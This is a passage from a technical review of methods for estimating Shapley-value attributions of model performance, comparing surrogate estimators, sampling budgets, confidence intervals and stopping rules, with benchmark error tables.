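4. Discard the trees and fit the chosen terms by weighted regression to the odd parts, $[v(S)-v(\bar S)]/2$, with the total fixed.

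With coefficients $\beta_T$, the estimate is

$$\hat\phi_j=-2\sum_{T\ni j,\ |T|\text{ odd}}\frac{\beta_T}{|T|}.$$

The −2 is the change in an odd term from 1 on the empty set to −1 on the full set, and the members of the group share it equally.

With 20 features and 2,088 subset values, the regression has 209 terms, so the trees select 189 interactions. The trees can miss an important interaction, but the estimates are still consistent, because the regression on all subsets gives the Shapley values for any set of terms that includes the single features. At smaller budgets the estimates have some bias, because the same values are used to select the terms and to fit their coefficients.

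With fewer than ten subset values per feature, there are too few to fit even the single-feature terms at the chosen ratio. The program then returns the trees' own Shapley values without any correction, so a user with 20 features and 150 subset values gets only the tree surrogate's estimates. With exactly 200 values for those 20 features, the method is an ordinary paired kernel regression, and it includes interactions only when there are more values.

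Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues varied the number of terms while keeping the budget at 10,000 subset values. With about 1,000 terms, the error was at least six times lower than without interactions in every task shown, and 62 times lower for the breast cancer data. Adding many more terms eventually made the estimates worse because the regression began to overfit the sample. Including even terms also made the estimates slightly worse because they took the place of useful interactions.

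They compared OddSHAP with a fixed sampling design by Zhou and colleagues, which assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero. The fixed design was more accurate than OddSHAP on most of the tree models but much less accurate on the neural networks, which still had such interactions. Performance metrics may resemble the neural networks, since they too can produce high-order interactions.

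### Choosing the next subset from the results so far

All these methods draw subsets from a distribution fixed in advance. If each subset value takes an hour of training, it may be worth choosing carefully which one to compute next. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) does this with a *Gaussian process*, a surrogate that predicts the value of every subset and measures how uncertain each prediction is.

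The Gaussian process treats the subset values as jointly normal. It assumes that subsets differing in few features have similar values, and it weights each feature by how much its presence matters. Fitting these weights to the results shows which subsets have nearly the same value. If feature 7 has hardly changed the score so far, its weight is small, and evaluating a known subset again with feature 7 added would provide little information. Sampling by size can't identify such redundant subsets because it treats all subsets of the same size alike.

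Because the Shapley values are weighted sums of the subset values, their estimates and uncertainties follow directly from the Gaussian process. The method chooses the subset with the largest *expected information gain* about all the Shapley values together, which we can write as

$$\mathrm{EIG}(S)=-\tfrac12\log\bigl(1-R_S^2\bigr).$$

Here $R_S^2$ is the share of the remaining uncertainty in $v(S)$ that knowing all the Shapley values would remove. A subset with a very uncertain value is a poor choice if that uncertainty has no bearing on the attributions.

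The procedure starts with $q+1$ subsets drawn by size. It then repeatedly evaluates the subset with the largest gain, among at most 1,024 candidates in larger problems, and refits the feature weights. The choices depend on the scores only through this refitting. With fixed weights, the gain depends on which subsets have been evaluated but not on their scores, so one could determine the whole sequence beforehand. The same is true of kernel regression with a fixed noise level.

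Rundel and colleagues kept the Gaussian process surrogate and changed only the rule for selecting subsets, to separate the effects of the two. Selecting by expected information gain worked best overall. Drawing subsets by size sometimes came close, and random selection was frequently much worse. Choosing the subset with the most uncertain value, which Slack and colleagues proposed for Shapley values in 2021, often did worse than random selection. These results support Rundel and colleagues' view that the selection rule contributes much of the method's accuracy.

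The estimates are consistent if the scores contain no noise, because the Gaussian process then passes through every evaluated score. At smaller budgets, they are biased towards its assumptions about the unevaluated scores. Scores are noisy if refitting a network from different starting weights changes them. If the Gaussian process allows for this noise, it no longer reproduces the evaluated scores exactly.

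### When fitting time matters

The table compares the methods for a model with 20 features and a budget of $m$ subset values.

| Method | Exact once all subsets are known | Unbiased at smaller budgets | Fitting work | Subset values needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolySHAP, up to order three | Yes | No | One regression with 1,350 terms | About 1,350, or 2,318 with pairing |
| ProxySPEX | No | No | One set of trees | No fixed minimum |
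| RegressionMSR | Yes | Yes, with cross-fitting | Ten sets of trees | No fixed minimum, but weak with small samples |
| OddSHAP | Yes | No | One set of trees and a regression with $m/10$ terms | More than 200 |
| ShaplEIG | Yes, without noise | No | About $q^4+m^3$ operations for the last choice | 21 to start |

The importance of fitting time depends on how long each subset value takes to compute. When attributing a single prediction of a tree model, each value takes very little time, so fitting can take up most of the runtime. In runtime tests by Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, polynomials of order three and four took longer than RegressionMSR for tree models with many features. The differences between the methods were negligible for an image classifier that had to run once per subset.

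Elaborate surrogates are easier to justify in performance attribution, because computing each subset value means running the model on a whole test set. A fast tabular model with 2,000 test rows and 100 background rows takes about 0.2 seconds per subset, or nearly eight minutes for 2,318 subsets. Fitting the third-order polynomial then requires about seven billion operations, which takes seconds. OddSHAP's fitting time is also small at this budget, but the regression's share grows with the cube of $m$, and Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions when budgets are large. They also simulated evaluation times from a millisecond to a second per subset. Even at a millisecond, the methods compared similarly by total running time and by number of subset values.

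If each refit takes a minute, the same 2,318 subsets take almost 39 hours, and no fitting method in the table adds noticeably to that. A surrogate that reaches the same accuracy with half the subsets saves 19 hours. Least-squares regression on compressed data is the exception among refitted models, because it takes only 0.0001 seconds per subset. In the five seconds spent fitting trees, it could compute 50,000 more subset values, so simple sampling is hard to beat there.

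ShaplEIG is best suited to slow refits. Its computation grows steeply with the number of values already computed, and Rundel and colleagues stopped at 512 values. For models with more than 16 features, they also refitted the weights only at scheduled steps. But choosing subsets one at a time prevents parallel training. At a minute per refit, 500 subsets chosen this way take more than eight hours, whereas 100 machines could train 500 randomly chosen subsets in five minutes. Choosing several subsets at once would allow some parallel training, but each choice would use less information.

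### Tests on performance rather than predictions

Rundel and colleagues compared ShaplEIG with RegressionMSR, kernel regression and permutation sampling for attributing performance. They divided the test performance of the tabular foundation model TabPFN among its features on three datasets, and the performance of other learning algorithms among groups of training data and among hyperparameters. ShaplEIG was at least as accurate as the other methods at nearly all budgets. However, the three feature datasets have only 8 or 10 features, and the maximum budget of 512 was more than enough to evaluate all 256 subsets of eight features.

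The papers that introduced PolySHAP, RegressionMSR and OddSHAP tested them only on single predictions, where recomputing a subset value always gives the same result. Scores from refitted models are noisier. Witter and colleagues added artificial noise to the subset values in one set of experiments and found their tree version particularly resilient, which is encouraging for refitting.

Anyone using a surrogate on a new metric can check its fit without extra evaluations, because cross-fitting predicts the value of each sampled subset using trees fitted without that subset. If these predictions are no closer to the true values than held-out predictions from kernel regression, the trees have captured no useful interactions, and the simpler kernel regression is enough.

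## Uncertainty from data and from sampling, and when to stop

Evaluating more subsets, or fitting a better surrogate to them, brings the attributions closer to what full enumeration would give on the same data, but it doesn't reduce the error from limited data. In an example from Hué and colleagues, the outcome is the sum of three independent features with variances 8, 4 and 1, plus noise with variance 4. They trained a linear regression on 1,000 rows, measured its R² on another 1,000, and divided that R² among the features.

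With the true coefficients and unlimited test data, feature 2 would have an XPER value of $2\times4/17$, or 0.471. The reported value is 0.420. The fitted coefficient was 0.974 instead of 1, which accounts for 0.012 of the difference, and the test sample accounts for 0.038. Subset sampling accounts for none of it, because three features have only eight subsets, which can all be enumerated.

In a linear model with R² as the metric, the XPER value is $2\hat\beta_jb_j$, where $b_j$ is the slope from regressing feature $j$ on the outcome in the test sample. Multiplying the standard error of that slope by $2|\hat\beta_j|$ gives the standard error of the XPER value due to test-set sampling. For feature 2 this is about 0.026, so an error of 0.038, about 1.5 standard errors, is not unusual.

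### Which errors matter for which target

| Source of error | If the target is this fitted model | If the target is the population | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample and random choices in training | Not an error, because they define the model | Matters | More training rows, averaging the predictions of several models |
| Test sample, including background rows | Matters | Matters | More test rows |
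| Choice of subsets or orderings | Matters | Matters | More subsets, better sampling |

A bank validating the model it runs doesn't need to widen its intervals to account for the training sample, since a different sample would have produced a different model. The hospital deciding which measurements to collect does need to widen them, because its question isn't about any one model. Both need to account for sampling error from the test set, unless they only want to describe performance on those particular test rows.

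### How much XPER values vary

Hué and colleagues isolated the training error in a simulation with two features. They drew 1,000 independent training samples of 300 rows and another 1,000 of 2,000 rows, fitted a model to each, and divided its R² on the same 700 test rows between the two features. They used every subset of features, so only the training sample varied. R² ranged from roughly 0.83 to 0.845. Feature 2's share of the total ranged from about 50% to 60% and consistently exceeded feature 1's. The shares varied less with the larger training samples.

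This shows that retraining rarely changes the ranking on those 700 rows, but the ranking could still be wrong for the population, because an unusual test set would push all the results in the same direction. The model also predicted very well. In a harder simulation from the same appendices, Hué and colleagues gave three features equal coefficients and similar variances, redrew 700 training rows and 300 test rows 5,000 times, and deliberately overfitted decision trees to these samples. The plotted shares of AUC for a single feature range from near zero to 0.7 or 0.8.

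Their test of subset sampling compares the estimates with the theoretical values, so the measured error also includes test-set error. With 20 equally important features, 2,000 test rows and 2,088 draws, the estimates were off by 3.5% on average. The formula for additive models implies that a test set of this size typically causes an error of about 2.6% by itself. Because the squares of independent errors add, the test set probably accounts for more than half of the squared error. Evaluating four times as many subsets would lower the average error only to about 2.9%.

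The results for seven features fit this explanation. Doubling the draws reduced the average error from 5.7% to 4.5%, a factor of 1.27, whereas pure sampling error should fall by a factor of 1.41. Subtracting a test-set error of 2.5% in quadrature from both figures gives a factor of 1.37.

For classification metrics, the size of the smaller class can matter more than the total number of rows. Hué and colleagues removed defaulters from the loan data until the default rate was 5%, then retrained the model. The car price's share of the sensitivity (the percentage of defaulters that the model identifies) fell below −60%, although it had been close to zero at higher default rates. They attribute such changes to the models being fundamentally different. But the test set now had only about 94 defaulters, and the reported sensitivity of 1.06% corresponds to one correctly predicted default, so a second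 would have doubled it. Percentage shares are especially unstable here because their denominator, the model's performance above the baseline, is so small.

### Confidence intervals for the population

Williamson and Feng built a procedure that accounts for both the data and the choice of subsets. Their target, the Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM), is the Shapley value under ideal refitting. The procedure has four steps:

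1. Draw $m=\gamma n$ subsets with the kernel weights, where $n$ is here the total number of rows and $\gamma$ is at least 1.
2. Split the rows into, say, five folds. For each distinct subset, train a model on four folds and score it on the fifth, rotate the folds, and average the five scores. No model is then scored on its own training rows.
3. Solve the kernel regression, with the baseline and the full model's score held fixed.
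4. Estimate the variance due to the data and the variance due to subset sampling, and add them.

In large samples, the variance of each attribution is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_j)\approx\frac{A_j}{n}+\frac{B_j}{m}=\frac1n\Bigl(A_j+\frac{B_j}{\gamma}\Bigr),$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times its square root on each side. To find $A_j$, one calculates how much each row affects the scores of the subsets, combines these effects with the Shapley weights, and takes their variance across rows. $B_j$ comes from the part of the subset values that the regression leaves unexplained, as in the covariance formula for kernel regression.

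The formula also shows why $m$ should grow in proportion to $n$. Suppose $A_j=B_j$. The interval is then 41% wider with as many draws as rows than with all the subsets, but only 5% wider with ten times as many draws. If the number of draws stays at 2,000 while the data grow to 200,000 rows, subset sampling contributes 100 times as much variance as the data, which removes most of the benefit of the extra rows. Increasing $m$ much faster than $n$ wastes computation, because the variance from the data, $A_j/n$, remains.

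Williamson and Feng tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets at each of five sizes, from 500 to 4,000 rows. The data had 200 features. Three affected the outcome directly, and four were only correlated with those three. They used boosted trees and twice as many draws as rows. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, rose to the intended 95% as the datasets grew. The method nearly always detected the three direct features, whose true shares of R² were 0.19, 0.29 and 0.23. It often missed the four correlated features, whose true shares ranged from about zero to 0.04.

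They also applied it to 4,000 intensive-care records with 37 features and had to train models for only 119 distinct subsets. They attribute this to the kernel weights causing many repeated draws. But 4,000 draws from the published distribution would contain about 3,000 distinct subsets. The program may have drawn each subset's *size* with the weight meant for an *individual* subset of that size. Nearly all the draws would then have 0, 1, 36 or 37 features, and the attributions would mostly reflect what a feature contributes when it is added first or last. The R function described on RDocumentation follows the same steps, so its users should check how many middle-sized subsets it draws.

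### Features with zero importance

The variance formula fails for a feature that adds nothing to any subset. The best possible predictions are the same with and without such a feature, so the effects of each row cancel and $A_j$ is zero. Only the subset-sampling part remains, and it shrinks as $m$ grows. The estimate still has a small error from imperfectly trained models. The formula omits this error, so using it to test features can result in useless ones being classified as important too often.

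Williamson and Feng's remedy is to estimate $\phi_j+v(\emptyset)$ on one part of the data and $v(\emptyset)$ on another, and to test whether the two differ. The comparison then includes the baseline's variability. This helps when the baseline varies between samples, as it does for accuracy, but a constant prediction always has an AUC of 0.5, and its R² hardly varies. In their simulations with R², the test nevertheless had the intended false-positive rate for an irrelevant feature. The test can also use a threshold $\delta$ instead of zero, which is often more useful because an increase of 0.0001 in R² rarely matters.

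### When the models are not good enough

SPVIM allows the fitted models to converge slowly because each subset's value is the highest score that its features can achieve. Near a maximum, a small error in the model lowers the score only in proportion to the error's square. If the model's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the resulting bias shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$ and becomes negligible relative to the interval's width.

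Other targets don't have this advantage. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) explain why a model performs worse in one setting than in another, such as a hospital readmission model that works for patients in general but not for heart-failure patients. They use Shapley values to divide parts of the gap among the variables. Inserting machine-learning estimates directly into their formulas would leave a bias that shrinks more slowly than the confidence interval, so larger datasets could make the coverage worse. They estimate the leading part of this bias and subtract it, and they prove that coverage then approaches the intended level as the samples grow.

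Paillard and colleagues doubt that expressive models satisfy even the $n^{-1/4}$ condition. The prediction error of neural networks and random forests may shrink at a rate closer to $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of features. With 20 features, ten times as much data would then reduce it by only about 10%. The models' excess risk can then exceed the test-set error, and an interval calculated without accounting for that risk will be centred on the wrong value.

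This is why they recommend averaging the models' predictions instead of their importance scores. If ten models have independent errors around the best prediction, each with a mean square of 0.04, averaging the predictions reduces the excess risk from 0.04 to 0.004. The reduction is smaller if the errors are positively correlated. Averaging models trained on different resamples of the data mainly reduces the error from limited training data, while averaging models trained with different random seeds reduces the error from the training algorithm. Averaging doesn't suit a bank studying one deployed model, because the average of ten models is a different model.

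### An interval that leaves out the orderings

Conditional SAGE needs intervals too, but it draws the values of left-out features from an estimated distribution, and the errors in that estimate must also be small. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) proposes intervals for a closely related quantity, which measures how well each subset of features reproduces the model's full prediction rather than the outcome. Under squared error, this quantity gives the same attributions as conditional SAGE if the model predicts the true conditional mean. The method also removes the bias from using few background draws.

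With 500 rows and five independent features, 91% to 96% of the intervals contained the true value. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage was much lower and fell further with more data. The last column of the table is a calculation explained below it.

| Rows | Coverage for feature 1 | Reported standard error | Actual standard deviation | Standard deviation if rows share orderings |
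|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76% | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 62% | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 2,000 | 46% | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

Gnasso attributes the failure to near-collinearity, which makes the conditional distribution hard to estimate. The sampling of orderings is a simpler explanation. The method uses 30 random orderings in each of three folds, and its formula suggests that all the rows in a fold share them. Feature 1 adds 8.41 when it comes before feature 2 and 0.76 when it comes after, so its gain has a standard deviation of 3.8 between orderings. Over 90 orderings, this gives a standard error of 0.40. The reported standard error reflects only differences between rows, so it leaves out an error that all the rows share. Combining the two standard errors gives the last column, which is close to the actual spread.

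If this explanation is right, more rows can't help, because the 90 orderings stay the same. Drawing separate orderings for each row would fix the problem, because the differences between rows would then include the ordering error. Pairing each ordering with its reverse would remove the ordering error in this example, where no interaction involves more than two features.

Assuming the wrong distribution for the left-out features also reduces coverage. When Gnasso assumed a normal dependence structure for two features that were actually more closely related at low values, coverage fell to 80% and 88%.

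### A stopping procedure

Standard errors from a sampling program usually describe only the sampling error. SAGE's published algorithm, for instance, draws a random test row for each ordering, and its standard errors approach zero as sampling continues even though the test set never grows. Gnasso notes that Burk and colleagues chose not to present SAGE's intervals as statistical inference in their R package, because their coverage had not been established. These intervals are still useful for deciding when to stop sampling:

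1. Run at least ten independent batches of equal size, and compute all the attributions in each. The standard deviation of a feature's batch results, divided by the square root of the number of batches, is its sampling standard error. Keep reversed orderings or complementary subsets in the same batch. For kernel regression, fit the final estimate to all the draws together, because averaging many small regressions keeps the bias of a small one.
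2. Estimate the test-set error by *bootstrapping*: draw test rows with replacement, recompute the attributions from stored predictions, and repeat a few hundred times. Use the same subsets or orderings each time, so that only the data vary.
3. Stop when the largest sampling standard error is below a chosen fraction, such as 2.5%, of the difference between the largest and smallest attributions. Covert and colleagues use this kind of relative tolerance for SAGE.
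4. Stop earlier if every sampling standard error is below a third of the feature's test-set standard error. Removing the rest of the sampling error would then narrow the combined interval by only about 5%.
5. Otherwise, add more batches and check again.

The fourth step prevents unnecessary sampling when the relative tolerance is too strict. If 20 features are equally important, the differences between their attributions are only noise. With independent test-set errors of equal size, the largest and smallest attributions would typically differ by 3.7 standard errors. A tolerance of 2.5% would then require a sampling error less than a tenth of the test-set error, just to measure differences that another test set would change. When one feature dominates, a tolerance relative to its attribution may be too loose to distinguish the others, so an absolute tolerance, such as 0.002 of AUC, is better.

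The R package shapr automates a similar procedure for single predictions. In its iterative mode, it starts with a few subsets, estimates the uncertainty of each attribution, and adds subsets until the results are precise enough.

### Has the ranking settled?

To compare two features with neighbouring ranks, we again take the standard error of the difference between their attributions, this time across batches. The same calculation on the bootstrap samples shows whether the ranking would hold on a new test set. If feature A ranks above feature B in all ten batches but in only 70% of the bootstrap samples, sampling more subsets won't resolve their order.

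In the loan data, five features each account for 8–10% of the AUC above the baseline, or roughly 0.020–0.025, so they differ by at most about 0.005. The test set has about 446 defaulters, which by a standard approximation gives the AUC itself a standard error of 0.014. The order of those five features is therefore doubtful even with full enumeration. The loan amount leads job tenure, the second most important feature, by about 0.055, so its first place is much safer.

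Rankings can also depend on the type of model. Williamson and Feng compared feature rankings from boosted trees and neural networks on the intensive-care data using Kendall's tau, which is the share of feature pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Tau was 0.71 for SPVIM (agreement on about 86% of pairs) and 0.37 for average absolute SHAP values (about 69%). A measure whose target doesn't depend on the model should give higher agreement, but agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since both SPVIM analyses could share the same sampling problem.

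### Subsets or data: an example

Suppose a model has 20 features and one of them has an estimated attribution of 0.040 AUC. We ran ten batches of 100 orderings on 2,000 test rows with 100 background rows, and each subset took 0.2 seconds to evaluate. The feature's batch averages have a standard deviation of 0.006, so its sampling standard error is $0.006/\sqrt{10}=0.0019$. Bootstrapping the test rows gives a standard error of 0.008, so the combined standard error is $\sqrt{0.0019^2+0.008^2}=0.0082$.

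| Orderings | Test rows | Sampling error | Test-set error | Combined | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0080 | 0.0082 | 1.1 hours |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0080 | 0.0081 | 4.2 hours |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0040 | 0.0044 | 4.2 hours |
| 250 | 8,000 | 0.0038 | 0.0040 | 0.0055 | 1.1 hours |

Three more hours of sampling would reduce the combined error by 2%, while using the same time to evaluate 6,000 more test rows would almost halve it. Even without extra computing time, using the larger test set with a quarter of the orderings reduces the error by a third. We should add test rows if more labelled ones are available, and stop if they aren't. If we had only 20 orderings, the sampling error would be 0.013, and we should sample more orderings first.

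### Why the first good-looking interval can mislead

A standard error is itself an estimate, and a program that checks it constantly will tend to stop when it happens to be too low. The estimated standard error has a 38% chance of being less than half the true one with two batches, but only about a 1% chance with ten. This is why the minimum is ten batches, even if the first two agree almost perfectly.

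Stopping as soon as two features look different causes a similar problem. If they are equally important, a single comparison at the 95% level wrongly separates them 5% of the time. Checking after each of ten equal batches, and stopping at the first apparent difference, raises the error rate to about 19%. Comparing many pairs of features raises it further.

Using the first ten batches only as a pilot is safer. If a feature's gain has a standard deviation of 0.06 between independent orderings and we want a standard error of 0.002, we need $(0.06/0.002)^2=900$ orderings. We can then run 900 new ones, without checking along the way, and report the interval from those alone. If computing subset values takes too much compute to discard the pilot, we can instead fix a few checkpoints in advance and require a stricter confidence level at each. For 20 simultaneous intervals at an overall level of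 95%, a simple correction is to extend each one 3.0 standard errors on either side of its estimate instead of 1.96.

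## Measured accuracy and cost as the number of features grows

A pilot run measures the sampling error for one model, but it requires choosing a method and a first budget beforehand. Published tests can help with these choices, although most cover attributions of single predictions rather than of performance. Hué and colleagues tested attributions of performance and, based on the results, recommend a budget of $2{,}048+2q$ subset values.

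### XPER with 7 to 20 features

Their simulated outcomes follow

$$y=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{q}\bigl(2x_j+x_j^2\bigr)+\varepsilon,$$

where the noise has variance 1 and the features have skewed distributions and moderate correlations. All the features play the same role, so each should get exactly $1/q$ of the total. Hué and colleagues gave the model its true coefficients, which rules out training error. For each number of features from 7 to 20, they drew one test set of 2,000 rows, estimated the XPER values for R² by kernel regression, and repeated the subset sampling 100 times. Their error measure is the average gap between the estimated and true shares, as a percentage of the true share.

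The errors ranged from 2.9% to 5.7%. The largest occurred with seven features and a budget of 25% of all coalitions, as Hué and colleagues count them. In that case, each feature's true share was 14.3%, and the estimates missed it by an average of 0.81 percentage points. With 20 features, the recommended budget of 2,088 draws gave an error of 3.5% and took less than five minutes on a workstation processor. The 50% budget took more than 100 minutes with only 15 features.

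These are shares of the difference between R² and the XPER baseline, not of R² itself. With 20 features, the formula for the outcomes implies an R² of about 0.96 and a baseline of about −0.96, so the contributions sum to 1.92 and each feature gets 0.096. An error of 3.5% in a feature's contribution is therefore about 0.003 in R². Shares also hide any error that scales all the attributions by the same factor.

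### Budgets larger than the number of subsets

The timings suggest that the percentage budgets refer to the inflated count of coalitions rather than to distinct subsets. With 15 features, 122,880 draws in 100 minutes works out to about 0.05 seconds per draw. Drawing half of the 32,768 distinct subsets in that time would mean 0.37 seconds per draw, and at that rate the recommended budget would take about 13 minutes instead of less than five.

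With eight or more features, even the 25% budget is at least as large as the number of subsets. Sampling used fewer draws than enumeration only under the 25% budget with seven features and under the recommended budget with 12 or more. In all other cases, enumeration would have taken no longer than sampling. At 0.05 seconds per subset, enumeration takes under two minutes for 11 features, 27 minutes for 15 and about 14 hours for 20.

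With 20 features, sampling saves a lot of computation, but the simulation is an easy case. Because the model is additive and the metric is R², a single random order and its reverse would give the exact attributions for the test data. That takes 40 subset values, including those of the empty and full sets. The unpaired regression used 52 times as many and still had a sampling error of roughly 2.3%, after removing the test-set error from its total error of 3.5%.

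The design also makes the percentages less informative about other models. Every feature is equally important, so a 3.5% error is always relative to a share of 5%. The same absolute error on a feature with a share of 0.5% would be a 35% error, and the features whose order is in doubt are usually minor ones. Another weakness is that there is only one test set for each number of features, so an unusual test set shifts all 100 repetitions together. Hué and colleagues suspect this is why the error goes up and down as features are added.

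### A budget that hardly grows

The rule $2{,}048+2q$ comes from the SHAP package, where it limits the work of explaining one prediction. It adds only two draws per extra feature, so the number of draws per feature falls from 207 with ten features to 104 with 20, 43 with 50 and 22 with 100. Musco and Witter proved a guarantee for drawing by size under which the squared relative error grows roughly in proportion to $q/m$. If interactions are equally strong, the rule's typical error would therefore be about twice as large with 100 features as with 20.

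A budget proportional to $q$ avoids this. It also makes permutation sampling easy to compare with the other methods, because each order requires $q-1$ subset values. A budget of 40 values per feature is therefore enough for about 40 orders, regardless of the number of features.

### Eight prediction tasks at 100 values per feature

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared OddSHAP with ten other estimators on eight tasks with 14 to 101 features. For each task, they attributed 30 randomly chosen predictions of one model. The film review and image models are neural networks. The other six are boosted trees, and their left-out features take values from 50 background rows. Exact Shapley values are available for all eight tasks. LeverageSHAP is kernel regression with subsets drawn by size, without replacement.

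The table gives mean squared errors in millionths. The errors depend on the scale of each model's predictions, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Task (features) | Subset values | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | PolySHAP, order three | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (14) | 1,440 | 620 | 77 | **31** | 80 | 46 |
| House prices (15) | 1,722 | 5,300 | 340 | 13 | **0.32** | 0.51 |
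| Images (16) | 1,705 | 120 | 35 | **10** | 38 | 13 |
| Breast cancer (30) | 2,281 | 110 | 32 | 300 | 40 | **4.2** |
| Synthetic, independent features (60) | 5,521 | 130 | 26 | 9.7 | – | **1.6** |
| Synthetic, correlated groups (60) | 5,521 | 140 | 25 | 76 | – | **6.2** |
| Health survey (79) | 5,864 | 3,500 | 620 | 240 | – | **58** |
| Crime rates (101) | 11,126 | 2,700,000 | 750,000 | 560,000 | – | **130,000** |

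Kernel regression has a lower squared error than permutation sampling in every row, by a factor of 3.4 to 16. The squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the budget, so matching kernel regression would take about that many times the evaluations. OddSHAP has a lower squared error than kernel regression in every row, by a factor that ranges from 1.7 for film reviews to almost 700 for house prices.

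The other two methods are less dependable. RegressionMSR has the lowest error on both neural networks, but on the breast cancer data its error is nine times that of kernel regression and higher than that of permutation sampling. PolySHAP has the lowest error on house prices, where interactions among three features evidently account for most of what a simple sum misses. On the neural networks, including these interactions does not reduce the error. With 30 features there are 4,060 three-feature terms and only 2,281 subset values for fitting them, and PolySHAP is slightly worse than the regression without them.

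The fixed sampling design of Zhou and colleagues, which ignores high-order interactions and is not in the table, does even better on the breast cancer data, with an error of 0.64. On film reviews, its error is 1,600, more than twice that of permutation sampling.

SVARM, which averages subset values directly, has 5.6 to 32 times the error of permutation sampling on the six tree models but about half the error on the two neural networks, where complicated interactions matter more.

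Some rankings depend on whether errors are summarized by the mean or the median. For crime rates, RegressionMSR has a lower mean error than LeverageSHAP (0.56 against 0.75) but a higher median error (0.36 against 0.27), because LeverageSHAP has much larger errors on a few of the 30 predictions. For images, the order of OddSHAP and RegressionMSR also differs between the mean and the median. Differences of less than a factor of two in the table are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

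### Relative errors at 40 values per feature

Witter and colleagues report errors relative to the size of the attributions, which makes the errors easier to interpret. They explained neural networks on the four smaller datasets and random forests on the four larger ones, and replaced each left-out feature with its value in a single baseline row. The table shows the square roots of their mean relative squared errors. An entry of 2% means that the vector of errors is typically 2% as long as the vector of true attributions.

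| Dataset (features) | Subset values | Permutation sampling | KernelSHAP | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (12) | 480 | 6.5% | 4.0% | 2.3% | **0.4%** |
| Forest fires (13) | 520 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.9% | **0.5%** |
| House prices (15) | 600 | 0.014% | 0.015% | **0.011%** | 0.014% |
| Bike sharing (16) | 640 | 7.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% | **2.5%** |
| Breast cancer (30) | 1,200 | 3.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% | **1.8%** |
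| Synthetic, independent features (60) | 2,400 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% | **0.8%** |
| Health survey (79) | 3,160 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% | **0.02%** |
| Crime rates (101) | 4,040 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | **0.5%** |

When the budget is proportional to the number of features, the errors don't rise as features are added. The hardest dataset has 16 features, and every method is within about 1% on the one with 101. The strength of the interactions makes a task hard, while the number of features mainly determines how much computation it needs.

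Witter and colleagues report that RegressionMSR's average squared error is 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's. That average comes almost entirely from the three datasets with the largest errors. On individual datasets, the factor ranges from about 280 for the health survey to below one for house prices, where LeverageSHAP is slightly better.

The two benchmarks give opposite results on the breast cancer data. RegressionMSR's squared error is a third of LeverageSHAP's in this benchmark and nine times as large in the other. Witter and colleagues explained a random forest with one baseline row, while Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues explained boosted trees with 50 background rows. They also used different budgets and different software to fit the surrogate trees. It is hard to say which difference matters most, but a method's accuracy in explaining one model is a poor guide to its accuracy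 on another model trained on the same data.

Flexible methods lose their advantage when evaluations are scarce. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues found that OddSHAP's results were comparable to those of RegressionMSR or LeverageSHAP when there were fewer than ten evaluations per feature, which is too few for OddSHAP's regression.

### Do these results carry over to performance?

Most of the differences in the second table would be too small to notice in a performance attribution. LeverageSHAP's errors there are all below 5%, whereas the AUC in the loan example has a standard error of 0.014, or 5.6% of the 0.25 to be divided among the features. The individual attributions are even less certain. Reducing the sampling error from 2% to 0.4% changes little when the test set contributes an error of 10% or 20%. If performance scores were as easy to approximate as these predictions, paired kernel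 regression with 40 values per feature would usually be enough.

They may be harder, because redundant features are common and produce high-order interactions under refitting. Suppose that three of 20 features are copies of one another. The score rises by $a$ when a subset contains at least one of them, so each copy has a Shapley value of $a/3$. The other 17 features each add a fixed amount, whatever the subset. With 2,088 subset values, the variance formulas for paired sampling give these standard errors.

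| | Reversed pairs of orders | Paired kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three copies | 9.5% of its value | 3.7% of its value |
| Each of the other 17 features | 0 | $0.01a$ |

For the copies, regression has a variance 6.6 times lower, within the range of its advantage over permutation sampling in the first benchmark. The tradeoff is a small error in the attributions of the 17 simple features. A budget that could reproduce the additive XPER simulation exactly leaves a noticeable error here, so a real model can easily need more draws than you would expect from that simulation.

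Noise from refitting is a smaller problem, at least for regression. Suppose retraining on the same subset changes the AUC with a standard deviation of 0.005. With 20 features and 800 subset values, this adds a standard error of only about 0.0005 to each attribution, because the noise averages out. Permutation sampling would add a little over twice as much. Errors that recur in every refit, such as those from poorly tuned small models, don't average out under either method.

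The longer time per evaluation matters more. The first benchmark's budget for 60 features was 5,521 subset values, which take 18 minutes to compute at 0.2 seconds each but almost four days at a minute per refit. Slow refits make users more likely to choose low budgets, where flexible surrogates help least.

Direct comparisons on performance are more limited than tests on predictions. The models that Rundel and colleagues refitted on feature subsets have few enough features to enumerate every subset, and Covert and Lee's tests on SAGE values support pairing but provide little evidence about the newer surrogates. For a refitted model with 50 features, one has to extrapolate from tests on predictions.

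### Choosing a method and a budget

One can often choose the estimator after running the model on the sampled subsets, because LeverageSHAP, RegressionMSR, PolySHAP and OddSHAP can all use the same sample of complementary pairs drawn by size. One can store those subset values, fit the kernel regression first, and then try a flexible surrogate without running the model again, keeping the surrogate only if it predicts held-out values better. Permutation sampling needs a different sample, so one has to choose it in advance. It makes most sense when a few features interact in complicated ways and the rest hardly interact, or when the models are refitted least-squares regressions, for which evaluating a whole ordering of the features takes little compute.

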